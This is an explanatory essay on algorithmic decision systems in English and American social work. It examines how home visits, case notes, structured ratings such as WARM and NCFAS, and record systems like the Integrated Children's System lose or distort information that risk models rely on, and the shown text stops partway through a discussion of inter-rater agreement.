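# Algorithmic decision systems in social work and what case records leave out

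## The objection and the systems it concerns

Social workers decide whether to look into a report of harm to a child, whether that child can safely stay at home, and how much help a disabled or elderly person needs. In several countries, public agencies now give them software to inform some of these decisions. An algorithmic decision system (ADS) turns recorded data into a score, a category, a budget or a recommendation about a person. It can use only what somebody has entered on a computer, and many objections to it start from this limit. In interviews that Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues published in *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), one British social worker feared that something might be lost if a decision rested on "only what you've managed to capture and write down". Another participant, who had left frontline practice for a doctorate, said assessments draw on information that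 is very hard to capture, "like the feel of when you go into a house".

The researchers, from the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, held thirteen hour-long interviews in February and March 2023. They recruited through the British Association of Social Workers, which represents more than 22,000 professionals. The association's head of policy and research approached sixteen people, nine of whom agreed, and an advertisement in its bulletin brought in four more. Ten of the thirteen were qualified social workers. Five worked on the front line, five in policy or management, and three in universities. None of them wanted AI to support decisions about people, but six suggested using it to find suitable local services for a family. The participants disagreed about whether software should transcribe conversations.

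Unanimity among thirteen people is weak evidence about a profession that had 99,191 registered members in England in 2021. The association chose most of the participants and the rest volunteered. Wassall and colleagues accept that the sample may not be representative, but they see no reason to suspect that it is biased against ADS in particular. One possible reason is that people with bad experiences of workplace software may be more willing to talk about them, and the participants described a long run of such experiences. Four of the five frontline workers had encountered little AI in their daily work, so most of them were probably judging a kind of system they had never used. The interviews seem more useful as a source of arguments than as a poll, and they include only professionals, not the families and adults whom the decisions affect.

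Some of the arguments have little to do with missing data. The social worker who worried about what gets written down also thought it would feel "horrible" to learn that a machine was making decisions about you. A participant who suspected that algorithms had been introduced "by stealth", inside the forms that set adult care budgets, objected mainly to the secrecy. Others doubted that any tool could handle context. One gave the example of Bangladeshi families, who often see handing a relative's care to outsiders as a failure by the family. An adult social care worker would consider that when deciding what help to offer, but a tool designed for a different population might not.

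### What social workers decide and what they record

Social work in England has two main branches, children's services and adult services. In children's services, a teacher, doctor, neighbour or police officer reports a concern, and someone at the local authority decides whether to take it further. If the concern looks serious, the social worker and a manager discuss with police and health staff whether to open a child protection investigation. Later decisions may include a plan of support, regular visits or an application to a court to remove the child. In adult services, a social worker assesses what a person can and cannot manage alone, which helps to determine how much care the authority will fund. American agencies, which often call the same staff caseworkers, use much of their software at an earlier point, when a hotline worker takes a call about a child and must decide, usually without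 having met the family, whether anyone should investigate.

All of this leaves a case record, which is everything an agency holds on a person or family: forms, ratings, dates, decisions, letters and written notes. Two parts matter especially for software. Case notes are the free text that social workers write about visits, calls and meetings. A structured assessment is a form on which a social worker, or sometimes a parent, rates set items on a fixed scale. Computers could add up ratings decades before they could analyse prose well, so older systems mostly ignore the notes. A frontline worker in adult care described the result to Wassall and colleagues. The worker's authority held assessments, support plans, letters, complaints and inquiry reports, nearly all in narrative form. Staff could count the reports they had produced but could not readily extract their contents or compare them with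 a neighbouring council's.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest ADS is a points-based form. It gives each answer in a structured assessment a number of points and adds them up. The total places the person in a band or produces a figure such as a weekly budget. A social worker could check the sum by hand if the agency discloses the weights. Child welfare agencies in the United States began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s, according to the StateScoop article *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*

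A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate how likely a recorded event is. Its developers start with a large set of old cases whose outcomes they know. A statistical procedure finds which recorded items, the model's inputs, tended to go along with the event, and gives each a weight based on how strongly it did. The model then applies those weights to a new case. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016 for its child abuse hotline. It draws on more than 100 variables from jail, welfare, health and other public records, and gives a score from 1 to 20, with higher scores for greater risk.

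A model's target is the event it predicts. In child protection, the target is usually a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Removal from home, for example, always leaves a record, while harm to a child often goes unseen. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University who ran a randomised trial of such a model in Northampton, Pennsylvania, told StateScoop that a high-risk result means the child has a very high likelihood of "being removed two years later". Removal may closely follow harm, but it is carried out by the agency and the courts, so a model that predicts removal is predicting what officials will do as well as what parents will do.

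Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work directly with text. One tool may draft a case note from the conversation during a visit, while another may turn a long file into a summary or a list of concerns. A tool that only transcribes a conversation is a borderline case of an ADS because it doesn't produce scores or recommendations, but it still shapes the record on which later decisions and scores depend. A summary that a manager reads instead of the file is much closer to a recommendation, because writing it involves choosing what the manager will see.

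### How widely agencies use them

The best current figures for England come from *Data and digital maturity in children's social care*, a survey the Local Government Association published with the Department for Education in July 2026. Heads of data and similar managers answered for 110 of the 151 authorities between mid-November and mid-December 2025. Of these authorities, 79% used AI in children's services. Among the users, 95% had Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that comes with standard office software, and 53% had Magic Notes, Beam's product for social workers. The Copilot figure may reflect little more than software already on staff laptops. The Magic Notes figure is more informative because an authority has to buy the product separately, and 46 had done so. The figures count authorities, so they do not show how many social workers use either tool or how often.

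Government policy is consistent with this. On 20 November 2026 ministers published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the first national guidance to cover AI in both children's and adults' social care. Authorities have no statutory duty to follow it. The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), gives examples of using AI to transcribe and summarise case notes, translate, search complex case histories and identify gaps in support, but none of using it to score families for risk.

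There is no comparable count for predictive risk models. The Local Government Association did not ask authorities whether they score families or use points-based forms. The closest evidence suggests that a small minority use predictive models. Asked to choose a description of their own service, 10% of managers picked the one in which predictive analytics support decisions, but that description also covers several other things. One authority listed a data system from Xantura, a company that sells predictive modelling to councils, and seven listed another commercial system, Sentinel. *State of the sector* (2025), the association's broader survey of council AI, put predictive AI at 20% of respondents and generative AI at 83%, but those figures span every council service from finance to social care, and only a third of councils replied. In its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI & technology in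 children's social care*, the Department for Education described its own information on how authorities use these tools in practice as limited.

A higher figure from 2018, when 53 of 152 English authorities were using predictive tools, is still cited, but it is out of date and never referred only to child protection. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* describes systems that flagged families at risk of debt, homelessness or ill health as well as future mistreatment of children. Hackney, in London, stopped using its commercial system after a public backlash and said that the expected benefits had not appeared.

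Any count from that period also depends on what councils were willing to call prediction. For *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics*, Gillies, Gardner and colleagues asked local authorities about their systems. Only 76 of 149 English councils said they used data analytics, although a national programme for "troubled families" required participating councils to link data sets to claim payment. Thurrock denied using predictive analytics in children's services while Xantura's website presented the council as a case study. Even so, Gillies and colleagues concluded that predictive analytics was not commonly used to sort child protection referrals.

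In the United States, too, only a handful of state and local agencies have adopted predictive risk models, among them Los Angeles County, New York City, Colorado and Oregon. When the federal government brought 21 agencies together to encourage wider use, StateScoop found that just four came from states where any county had such a model. A social worker in England today is therefore more likely to encounter AI that helps write case records than AI that uses them to score families. The 2023 participants objected to scoring, but the worry about what gets recorded applies to both uses.

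### What "reductive" can mean

Wassall and colleagues sum up much of the resistance by saying that practitioners find ADS too reductive. That word covers at least three complaints, and evidence that addresses one may not address the others.

One complaint is that the record leaves things out. The feel of a house is especially hard to record because the social worker may be unable to put it into words. Much of the missing information is more ordinary. Nobody had time to write it down, the form had no box for it, or another agency recorded it in a file that was never linked to the social worker's. The Local Government Association found that 79% of authorities collect a child's NHS number in all child protection and care cases, but only 49% do so across all children's social care and 28% in early help, the support that families get before problems become serious. Without a shared number, matching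 a child's social care file to a health record is harder. More staff time and better systems could fix these ordinary omissions, but would do little to capture the feel of a house.

Another complaint concerns what the record does contain, since somebody wrote it for a particular purpose and reader. The participant who spoke of capturing and writing down said that the data social workers gather depend "on individuals and on subjective judgements". A frontline colleague said that when written work is sent for authorisation, somebody reformats it and adds words so that it "reads well to our managers". Families have few chances to respond to what is written. According to the Local Government Association, 5% of authorities have technology that lets parents or carers view their children's records, and 14% have technology that lets them add anything. For children and young people, the figures are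 4% and 18%. People can ask for their files by other routes, but few will see an entry when it is made.

Fuller records would not fix this, since a longer note may just contain more of its author's opinion. The problem also extends beyond single cases, because a predictive risk model learns from thousands of such entries. The University of Bristol warns that missing values, and the way people frame or understand a question on a form, can greatly affect whether the model's predictions are trustworthy.

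The remaining complaint is moral. Even if the record were complete and fair and the score predicted well, some people would still say that an official who treats a person as a set of data points wrongs that person. One participant's insistence that each set of individual circumstances "is unique" can be read as this complaint or as a prediction that general tools will make mistakes. More accurate tools would address the prediction but not the moral claim, which depends on how public bodies ought to treat people.

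### Deciding without the system

People also make social work decisions with incomplete information. A manager who approves a plan has often never been inside the house and relies on what the social worker wrote or said, as do the police officer and the nurse who join a discussion about whether to investigate. Any report to a court omits most of what its author saw. That an ADS omits something is therefore a weak objection to it, unless the omission makes decisions worse than the ones people would have reached without the system.

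A model must give two families with identical records the same score. A social worker who has visited both may feel that something is wrong in one of the homes. If the worker is right, a decision that followed the score would miss a child in danger. But the worker may instead be reacting to poverty, clutter or an unfamiliar way of running a household. In that case, relying on the record keeps a prejudice out of the decision, which may be better for it. The interviews don't show how often each of these happens.

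Erin Dalton, who directs the human services department in Allegheny County, told StateScoop that "the gut isn't just that good at this," arguing that hotline workers struggle to process so much information about families they know little about. She is defending her own department's tool, and her remark does not establish how good a social worker's judgement is after several visits. Her point is fair at the hotline, though, because the person taking the call has not been to the house and so has no first-hand impression that the score could leave out.

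Whether a score replaces human judgement or supplements it also matters. In a 2016 report for the Department for Education, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British policy consultancy that began inside the government, addressed the reductive nature of data entry. According to Wassall and colleagues, the consultancy accepted that each case is likely to be a unique combination of many factors, but still thought an ADS could give social workers useful extra information, such as how a case was likely to turn out. On that view, social workers would consider the software's analysis of the case file alongside their own impressions of the home. The interviews provide no evidence on whether people combine the two well in practice.

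The social worker who raised the original worry had a further doubt, which would apply even if the data were rich. In this participant's experience, big decisions are already shared with a manager or made jointly with health and police, and the small everyday ones are harder. If that is typical of English practice, a score for a big decision there has to improve on the judgment of several professionals who can question one another, while at an American hotline it has to improve on something closer to one worker's judgment of a telephone call.

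## What a case record keeps of a home visit

In *Making home visits* (2018), Harry Ferguson, a professor of social work, describes following a social worker into the home of a nine-year-old boy he calls John, amid allegations of hitting, neglect and emotional abuse. The social worker had visited a week earlier and told the parents to clean the house. This time six young men were drinking lager in the street, and one, sitting on the family's gate, took a few minutes to move. Inside, the house smelled foul, and the curtains were closed on a hot, sunny day. John's 17-year-old cousin, who had been aggressive to other social workers, sat bare-chested on the settee and never looked up from his phone. After four minutes of awkward questions, the social worker suddenly suggested looking round the house, which she normally left until later in a visit.

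Mrs Jones led the social worker upstairs to two bedrooms with no doors. In John's room, piles of clothes and bedding reached almost to the top of the window and hung over his bed. Something solid blocked the way into a third bedroom, and Mrs Jones made it clear that the social worker would not see inside. Downstairs, the social worker inspected the kitchen, which she had avoided the week before because she was afraid of the family's two huge dogs. When she sat down again, the mood had lifted, and they talked for 40 minutes, mainly about John. Afterwards she told Ferguson that the house was like "stepping into another world".

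Ferguson spent three months in each of two English local authorities and watched 24 social workers make 71 home visits, interviewing them on the way there and back. Few families were ready and waiting. He argues that no procedure can tell a social worker how to move through a particular house, so social workers improvise, guided partly by smell, sound and the feel of a room. Those senses can also hinder them. One social worker left a dirty house after 45 minutes without challenging the father about neglect, and said, "I'll have to go back because I don't believe half of it." Ferguson found that social workers saw and related to the children in most of the practice he observed, but lost their focus on the child on a small number of visits. The case record of such a visit cannot include answers to questions the social worker never asked.

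His article doesn't compare the visits with what the social workers later wrote about them. The evidence for the later steps comes from studies of other social workers.

### What the family lets an official see

Parents usually know that a child protection visit can end in the removal of their children. One mother, who had already lost five children to care, kept a social worker on the doorstep for 14 minutes, demanding reassurance that she would keep her remaining child, and never let the social worker in. A parent in her position has reason to refuse entry whether or not anything is wrong inside. On another visit, a father said nothing that sounded like a refusal, but he stood in a bedroom so that the social worker could see the baby's cot only from the doorway.

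Children hold back too. Social workers saw children alone on 15 of the 71 home visits, nine times in a bedroom. Some parents who had agreed to this walked in or made a noise outside the door to end it. Ferguson concludes that living with someone who has harmed them can leave children too frightened to speak truthfully. Many of the social workers therefore also wanted to see children at school or elsewhere, but some children had only ever talked to a social worker at home.

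Families may say more once they trust a social worker, but that trust takes time. *The Munro Review of Child Protection Interim Report* (Munro, 2011) quotes a parent on talking about frightening things: "You have to know someone, trust them." A social worker on a first visit has to decide what to do next without that trust.

Social workers notice when parents hold back, and they draw conclusions from it. For *Making Sense of the Initial Home Visit*, Laura Cook of the University of East Anglia telephoned 18 social workers straight after each had first visited a new family. She found that all of them used a parent's openness to judge risk. She warns that this may count against parents who are anxious or speak English as a second language. Relying on openness can also make a social worker too trusting. One decided to close a case apparently because the parent seemed open, despite a long history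 of similar concerns. If a social worker writes down how open a parent seemed, the file contains a judgement about the parent in place of the missing information.

### From the parked car to the form

Many of Cook's participants spoke to her while still parked around the corner from the house. Besides openness, they had considered whether the parent's story made sense, whether the parent's emotions fitted it, how warmly the parent spoke of the child and whether the parent accepted responsibility. Twelve of the 18 had met the parents without the child. They would typically see the child later, at school or college, but some meant to close the case without ever watching parent and child together. In those cases, how the parent talked would strongly influence the assessment before anyone wrote it down.

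Social workers' judgement of what is relevant also depends on what they have learned to look for. For *Knowledge Strategies for making Safeguarding decisions in Social Work*, Kleipoedszus (2024) asked 24 social workers to think aloud while they worked through written cases. Parental capacity, domestic violence and mental health strongly affected their reasoning. The social workers also tended to rate the risk higher as information accumulated, so the length of a file might in itself raise concern about a family. A detail that fits none of the familiar headings, such as the change of mood after the walk round John's house, is presumably less likely to reach the file.

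None of these studies measured how much a social worker forgets between making a visit and recording it, but there are many opportunities for details to be lost. *The Chiasmus of Design* (Wastell, White and colleagues, 2009) draws on about 240 days spent observing and analysing the work of 15 assessment teams in five English and Welsh authorities. An administrator described filling five or six pages with notes during a rush of telephone calls and later struggling to make them out. Some of the busiest teams asked students to catch up on records for cases the students knew nothing about.

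More was lost through the form these teams used, the initial assessment form of a national recording specification called the Integrated Children's System (ICS). It typically ran to ten pages, with well over twenty text boxes on matters such as a child's self-care skills and the family's social integration. Staff in all five authorities had taken to completing the front, on the referral, and the back, on the outcome, while skipping the pages about the child in between. At one authority the researchers read 65 records and found it very difficult to form a picture of a child or family from the bits of narrative spread across the boxes.

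### Before sign-off

A manager then has to approve the assessment. One participant in the British interviews complained of rewording at this point, which can change the meaning of an answer without making it false. One social worker told Wastell and colleagues about a new manager's advice on the question "has the child been seen?" The social worker could answer yes even if only a teacher had seen the child, so long as the text made that clear. Anyone who read the text would know what had happened, but an ADS that used only the yes-or-no answer would treat the case as if the social worker had seen the child.

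Managers also add notes to children's files. *'The activity does not archive well'* (Wilkins, Jones and Westlake, 2018) compared ten audio recordings of supervision, the regular meetings at which a social worker and a manager discuss cases, with the managers' notes. Every recording included something the researchers thought significant that the manager's note left out. Managers usually recorded good news. When a social worker reported that a girl called Mary was enjoying college and work experience, the manager wrote it down in some detail. In several other recordings, social workers said that they were stuck or that things were getting worse for the family, but almost none of this appeared plainly in the notes.

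Wilkins and colleagues do not accuse the managers of misleading anyone. They think much of what happens in supervision would be hard to write down even with ample time and training. But that difficulty alone would not explain why managers recorded success so much more often than failure. A system that learned from notes like these would find improvement in nearly every case. The sample is small, though, and comes from a single London authority, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as significant.

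### Four kinds of loss

Some of what is lost along this route is hard to put into words. Cook's participants spoke of a "niggle", a "bad vibe" or a "mental ping". One felt such a ping when a father could not recall very recent contact with his previous social worker, but she could not at first say why it bothered her. While talking to Cook, she considered several explanations, from a poor memory to deliberate concealment, and decided to go back to the case file. The conversation helped her in a way that a longer form probably would not have, and after it she could have written the point in a sentence or two. This suggests that social workers can put more of what they sense on a visit into words than it seems at the time, although Cook's interviews can't show how much more.

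Cook also did not check whether the hunches were right. Her participants remembered suspicions that later information confirmed, but people may forget the ones that were never confirmed. She recommends treating intuition as a hypothesis to test. If she is right, a file that omits the feeling may lose little, as long as it includes what prompted the feeling and what the social worker found when they checked.

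Much of the other information is easy to describe if someone has the time. Ferguson conveyed the smell, the closed curtains and the heaped bedding in ordinary prose. The blocked bedroom, which may matter more to John's safety than any of them, needs only one sentence. More time for writing would recover this kind of detail, but in a 2022 survey cited in Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review*, children's social workers said that paperwork on their cases already took up 59% of their working time. Ferguson found that the burden of recording could make visits less frequent and sometimes shorter. Unless caseloads fall, social workers who write fuller notes may have less time for visits and so observe less to record.

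More time with the family might recover what people withhold on purpose, but a better form or more time at a desk will not. When a social worker or manager prefers not to record that a case is going badly, the remedy depends on what happens to people who do record such problems.

A form can also include every fact but lose the connections between them. The state of John's bedroom might go under housing, his cousin's aggression under family history and his mother's refusal in a separate case note. A reader could miss that John was living with all three at once. A better form would help most with this problem, because a single chronological account keeps the facts together. It would help a human reader more than it would help an ADS that uses only ratings and dates.

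### Writing for other readers

A case record does more than describe the family. Wilkins and colleagues note that courts may use it as evidence and employers may use it to judge a social worker's competence. Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, has said that it gathers almost all its evidence by looking at individual children's experiences, including through their electronic records. Funding can also depend on data, as it did under the "troubled families" programme. Children may also read their own records once they are adults. One adult who grew up in care described the "very emotional" experience of receiving a folder that covered life from eight weeks old to 18.

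Archivists traditionally regarded records as impartial because people created them while doing something else, not for posterity. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, describes sustained challenges to that view. A social worker who expects a judge or an inspector to read a note has reason to write it for them. *From Passive Subjects to Active Agents* adds that scrutiny of case records usually follows a failure to protect a child and tends to link poor recording with poor practice.

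The sociologist Harold Garfinkel offered an explanation for why such records disappoint outsiders. In the 1960s he and a colleague, Egon Bittner, tried to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's files to study how it selected patients for treatment, and found much of the information missing. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) they argued that there were "good" organisational reasons for these "bad" records, reasons that made sense to the people working there. Staff could not know which facts anyone would want later, and collecting them all would take time from more pressing work. They were also reporting on their own conduct. Above all, they wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic and could fill in whatever a brief entry left out. Those colleagues had to be able to use the file to show, if anyone asked, that the clinic had dealt with the patient properly. Garfinkel contrasted this with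 an actuarial record, such as a bank ledger, which a stranger can read and add up.

Most of this carries over to social work. When staff in five authorities skip the same part of a form, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. Wastell and colleagues use Garfinkel's phrase to explain why social workers bend the rules. Similarly, Ngin found in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* that the notes nurses consider most useful mostly stay out of the patient's official record.

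Garfinkel's account of why staff write thin records fits social work less well when it comes to readers. A child's file may go to a court or to a new social worker who has met nobody involved, and neither can fill the gaps as a close colleague could. The stakes also differ, since a family may lose a child partly because of what the file contains. Explaining why records are thin doesn't make them good enough for these uses. Thin records are an even greater problem for developers of predictive risk models, who need something close to a ledger but have entries that staff wrote for one another and for auditors.

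### The Integrated Children's System

If staff have good reasons for keeping thin records, ordering them to keep fuller ones may not work. The English government tried something close to this with the ICS, which it conceived in 2000 and extended nationally from early 2007. Between those dates, a public inquiry into the death of a child, Victoria Climbié, heavily criticised how referrals and assessments were handled in Haringey, north London. The ICS was a standard for the data, the forms and the order of the steps, which commercial software had to meet. Staff had one day to decide how to respond to a referral, then seven working days to complete an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. The software logged each step for audit, and in one authority it used traffic lights to show how much time was left.

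Wastell and colleagues found that staff adapted to the software in ways that made the records worse. The system required a separate record for each child, so some social workers wrote one account general enough to fit every sibling and pasted it into each record. Entries locked after 24 hours, and getting permission to improve the wording was too much trouble. Some teams logged an assessment as complete to meet the deadline but quietly kept the case open while they found out more. This was probably safer for the child, but it made the recorded completion date false. The subtitle of *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2009) reverses Garfinkel's phrase to refer to "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records, which fits a false date that satisfied the auditors.

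In August 2007 a 17-month-old boy, whom newspapers called Baby P, died in Haringey. After the trial in November 2008 the press blamed the ICS for keeping social workers at their screens, and the trade union Unison reported disputes over the system in several places. Wastell and colleagues went further, arguing that the system put children at greater risk. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the forms. They saw staff take short cuts that could plausibly lead to mistakes, but they did not compare harm to children before and after the system arrived, and they describe their own tone as polemical. *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) and *When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) are similarly critical, but the three papers share several authors and should not count as independent findings.

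In June 2010, the government asked Eileen Munro, a former social worker and a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection. By the time of her final report, the government had dropped the requirement to use the ICS, although most councils still had software built around it. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) recommended abolishing the fixed deadlines for assessments because they distorted practice. Munro wanted new recording systems to maintain a "systemic and family narrative", an account of all the events involving the child, the family and the professionals. She thought the needs of frontline staff should normally take priority when they conflicted with those of management reporting. She observed that managers frequently make the decisions on a case without knowing the family well, if at all. Her review draws on many consultations and visits,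 but it isn't independent confirmation of the earlier research, since Sue White and David Wastell both served on its advisory groups.

Some of Munro's proposals lasted. Social workers now carry out a single assessment instead of an initial and a core one, and the main statutory guidance is less than half its former length. But ten years later, another government-commissioned review found that the underlying problems remained, and the 59% figure for paperwork dates from the year after that. Munro told Community Care in 2024 that spending cuts were largely to blame and that she had underestimated how hard it would be to move away from compliance. Directors who get a bad Ofsted judgement are likely to lose their jobs, she said, and a record of having followed procedure protects staff when a child dies. If she is right, replacing the ICS software would not have been enough to change what people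 wrote.

### The case for writing it down

Munro's report calls recording a key social work task whose importance to protecting children "cannot be over-estimated", and she did not conclude that social workers should write less and trust their instincts more. Balkow and Lillis, in *Social Work Writing and Bureaucracy*, likewise criticise defensive report writing while asking the profession to pay more attention to writing well.

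Having to justify a judgement can improve it. A social worker told Wastell and colleagues about a manager who wanted an assessment finished before a health visitor had called back, on the grounds that the outcome would not change. The social worker disagreed and refused, saying, "I'm not putting my name to that." It would have been easier to give an opinion that nobody had to sign. Writing may also provide some of the help that Cook's participants got from telephone interviews, in which they had to explain what lay behind an impression. It would help less when staff complete a form by pasting in the same paragraph for each child.

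A written record also gives other people something to check. *CYP Now's Good record keeping is vital social work skill* describes the treatment of the writer's husband after a heart attack, when more than 20 people dealt with him in 24 hours. Each new person consulted the notes and went over the details with him. The example supports keeping records, but it depends on the patient being there to correct them, which few English families get the chance to do.

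Files can also correct a social worker's impression. The parent who seemed so open to one of Cook's participants had a long history of similar concerns, and a colleague who knew only that history might well have kept the case open. Wastell and colleagues criticized the forms, but they used case files to discover that some children had gone through repeated initial assessments of increasing severity before anyone took the case further. A social worker on any one of those visits might not have noticed the pattern. But these checks work only if someone has written down the bad news. An inspector who read only the ten supervision notes that Wilkins and colleagues studied would have found some progress in every case.

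## How judgements become ratings, points and categories

A social worker can leave bad news out of a case note without anyone noticing. A structured assessment makes that harder because every item needs an answer, even if it is "unknown". But the worker also has to turn what happened in the home into one of a few fixed values.

### From an impression to a number

The North Carolina Family Assessment Scale is a form on which social workers rate family life from +2, a clear strength, to -3, a serious challenge. According to the National Family Preservation Network's *NCFAS-G Sample Scale & Definitions* (2022), the general version has nine domains, such as parental capabilities, family safety and family health, each with six or eight subscales. A rating of zero means "adequate", and a public agency has no legal or ethical reason to intervene at that level or above.

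One subscale covers how parents supervise their children. At +2, parents choose babysitters carefully and know their children's friends. At 0, they have a basic knowledge of where the children are. At -3, they sometimes leave toddlers unattended or with people who are drunk or on drugs. The form does not define the points in between. Suppose a mother leaves a toddler with his 11-year-old sister for an hour each afternoon while she finishes work. One social worker might choose -1 because the girl seems sensible, and another might choose -2 because the mother did not see why anyone would worry. The worker then makes a separate judgement of parental capabilities as a whole, rather than averaging the subscales.

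The gaps are deliberate. In *Development, Intent, and Use of the North Carolina Family Assessment Scales*, Kirk (2012), the scale's main developer, argues that laws, judges and local standards differ too much for one set of definitions. Some American judges treat any illegal drug use by a parent as evidence of maltreatment, while others let the family stay together during treatment. Kirk therefore leaves each agency to decide what counts as adequate, and wants social workers and supervisors to argue about the points in between. He says the ratings should inform a decision to remove a child but not determine it. Leaving definitions to agencies makes sense for a form that two colleagues discuss, but it makes scores pooled from many agencies hard to compare, since the same parent might get a 0 in one county and a -2 in the next.

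The ratings also leave out detail that the worker had. If one child in a family has a behaviour problem, the worker rates the whole family as having it, so the rating does not show which child has the problem. Ratings can also hide the fact that information was missing. In a test of the scale, Kirk and Martens (2012), in *An Examination of the Cultural Competence and Inter-Rater Reliability*, found that many social workers marked individual subscales "unknown" because the written case didn't cover them, but nearly all of them still rated the domain. A system that used only the domain ratings could not distinguish a well-founded -1 from a guess.

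The meaning of a negative score can change when another organisation adopts the scale. The scale's publisher says that services "may be warranted" for a family scoring below zero, and that the family may take them up voluntarily. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, used the scale in England and Wales from 2011 to 2014. A diagram in its evaluation, *Evidence based decisions in child neglect* (Williams, 2015), describes scores below zero as indicating "a requirement for statutory intervention".

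### Ratings and notes by the same worker

The same social worker usually writes the case notes and fills in the ratings, so the two ought to match. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) checked this using about 2,000 cases from Washington State. Social workers there had rated each family from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that more than 30 American states adopted. An earlier research team had read the notes on the same cases and assigned numerical codes to what the notes described. For physical abuse to the head, for example, the codes ran from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death).

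Saxena and colleagues identified eleven matters that appeared in both sources. They then calculated two percentages: how often the social worker had recorded a rating of no risk when the notes described at least a moderate risk, and how often the rating was moderate or higher when the notes indicated no risk.

| Matter covered by both sources | Risk in the notes, rated as no risk | No risk in the notes, rated moderate or higher |
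|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Negative emotional condition of child | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's bad or difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% | not given |
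| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.7% | not given |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |
| Positive social support | not given | 5.2% |

When the notes described an unsafe home, the social worker had rated the home as no risk 31.5% of the time. This is not a percentage of all the families. Saxena and colleagues do not give the number of cases behind each percentage, and some of those numbers may be tiny. The three figures for medical evidence exactly match one case in four, two in 21 and one in 27. But the first column probably understates the disagreement, because a rating of 1 or 2 did not count as a mismatch however serious the risk in the notes.

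Saxena and colleagues warn against reading the table as a list of the form's mistakes. In their example, a social worker concludes that someone has sexually abused a child and rates the risk as high. The child's main caregiver has since acted to protect the child, so the worker writes in the notes that there is no continuing danger. Both entries are correct. Entries may also differ because the worker filled them in at different times, and the family's situation changed or the worker forgot something in between.

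The 45.4% for self-protection may have an equally innocent explanation, since no baby can protect itself, even in a safe home. A social worker could truthfully give a high rating and have no danger to write about. A worker might also describe a family's unpaid rent in the notes but rate economic hardship as no risk because she doesn't think being poor endangers the child. Rating an unsafe home as no risk is harder to explain, unless the family had fixed the problem by then. The earlier researchers may also have misread some notes, and the later ones may have paired items that did not mean quite the same thing. Finding out whether the ratings or the notes were right would have required a third source, such as an independent visit to the family.

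The mismatch matters for an ADS even if nobody can say which source is right. A model that used only the ratings would find nothing wrong with nearly a third of the homes that social workers had described as unsafe.

### Cooperation with the agency

Saxena and colleagues also examined which WARM items were associated with a social worker's overall rating of risk. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change when one item changes and the others stay the same. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest odds ratio, with each one-point worsening in the rating multiplying the odds of overall risk by 1.52. For a family with an even chance of being classed as at risk, one point would raise the chance to about 60%, and two points to about 70%.

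Cooperation was not clearly the most influential item, however. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.29 to 1.80, and the interval for nurturance, which had an odds ratio of 1.48, runs from about 1.16 to 1.90. The odds ratios for the caregiver's stress (1.41) and the child's age (1.40) were slightly lower. Oddly, a worse rating for the child's role in the family, as it related to the second caregiver, was associated with lower odds of overall risk, which suggests that the items overlap too much to interpret separately. Because the outcome was also a rating on the same form, the model shows which ratings were associated with social workers' opinions about risk. It does not establish that uncooperative parents harm their children more often.

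Still, the item's position near the top is worrying because cooperation, unlike a child's age, depends on the relationship between a parent and a particular social worker, and only the worker rates it. It depends partly on whether the worker listens, turns up when expected and treats the family with respect. The mother in Ferguson's study who kept a social worker on the doorstep would presumably have got a bad rating. A worker she trusted might have given her a better one in the same week, with no change in how she looked after her child.

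A social worker's impression of how cooperative a parent is can affect other ratings. Saxena and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 and above between cooperation and other fairly subjective ratings of the care a parent provides. Parents who care well for their children may be easier to work with. But a social worker may also think less of a parent's warmth and skills after that parent has shut the door on her. Several ratings on the form would then reflect the same bad meeting, and a model that treated them as separate evidence would count that meeting several times.

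There are reasons to keep the item. If a parent won't let anyone see a child, the agency can't check whether the child is safe, and Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research that links engaging families to whether abuse recurs. They object to treating a parent's response to the agency as a fixed quality of the parent, without asking what the agency did. A form could record separately what the worker tried and what the parent refused.

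### How far social workers agree

If ratings depend so much on who fills in the form, different social workers should often rate the same family differently. Researchers test this by giving several people the same written case. The simplest measure is the percentage of ratings that match, but people who answered at random would also match some of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

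kappa = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It may be low for something as rare as sexual abuse even when agreement is high, a weakness that Vial, Assink and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, call the prevalence problem. Suppose two social workers each rate 100 families for a danger that both see in 48 families and neither sees in another 48. They disagree on the other four, with each seeing the danger in two, so they agree on 96% of the families and kappa is 0.92. Now suppose both see the danger in only one family, neither sees it in 95, and they disagree on four in the same way. They still agree on 96% of the families, but kappa falls to 0.31, because two people who almost always answer "no" would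 agree most of the time by chance.

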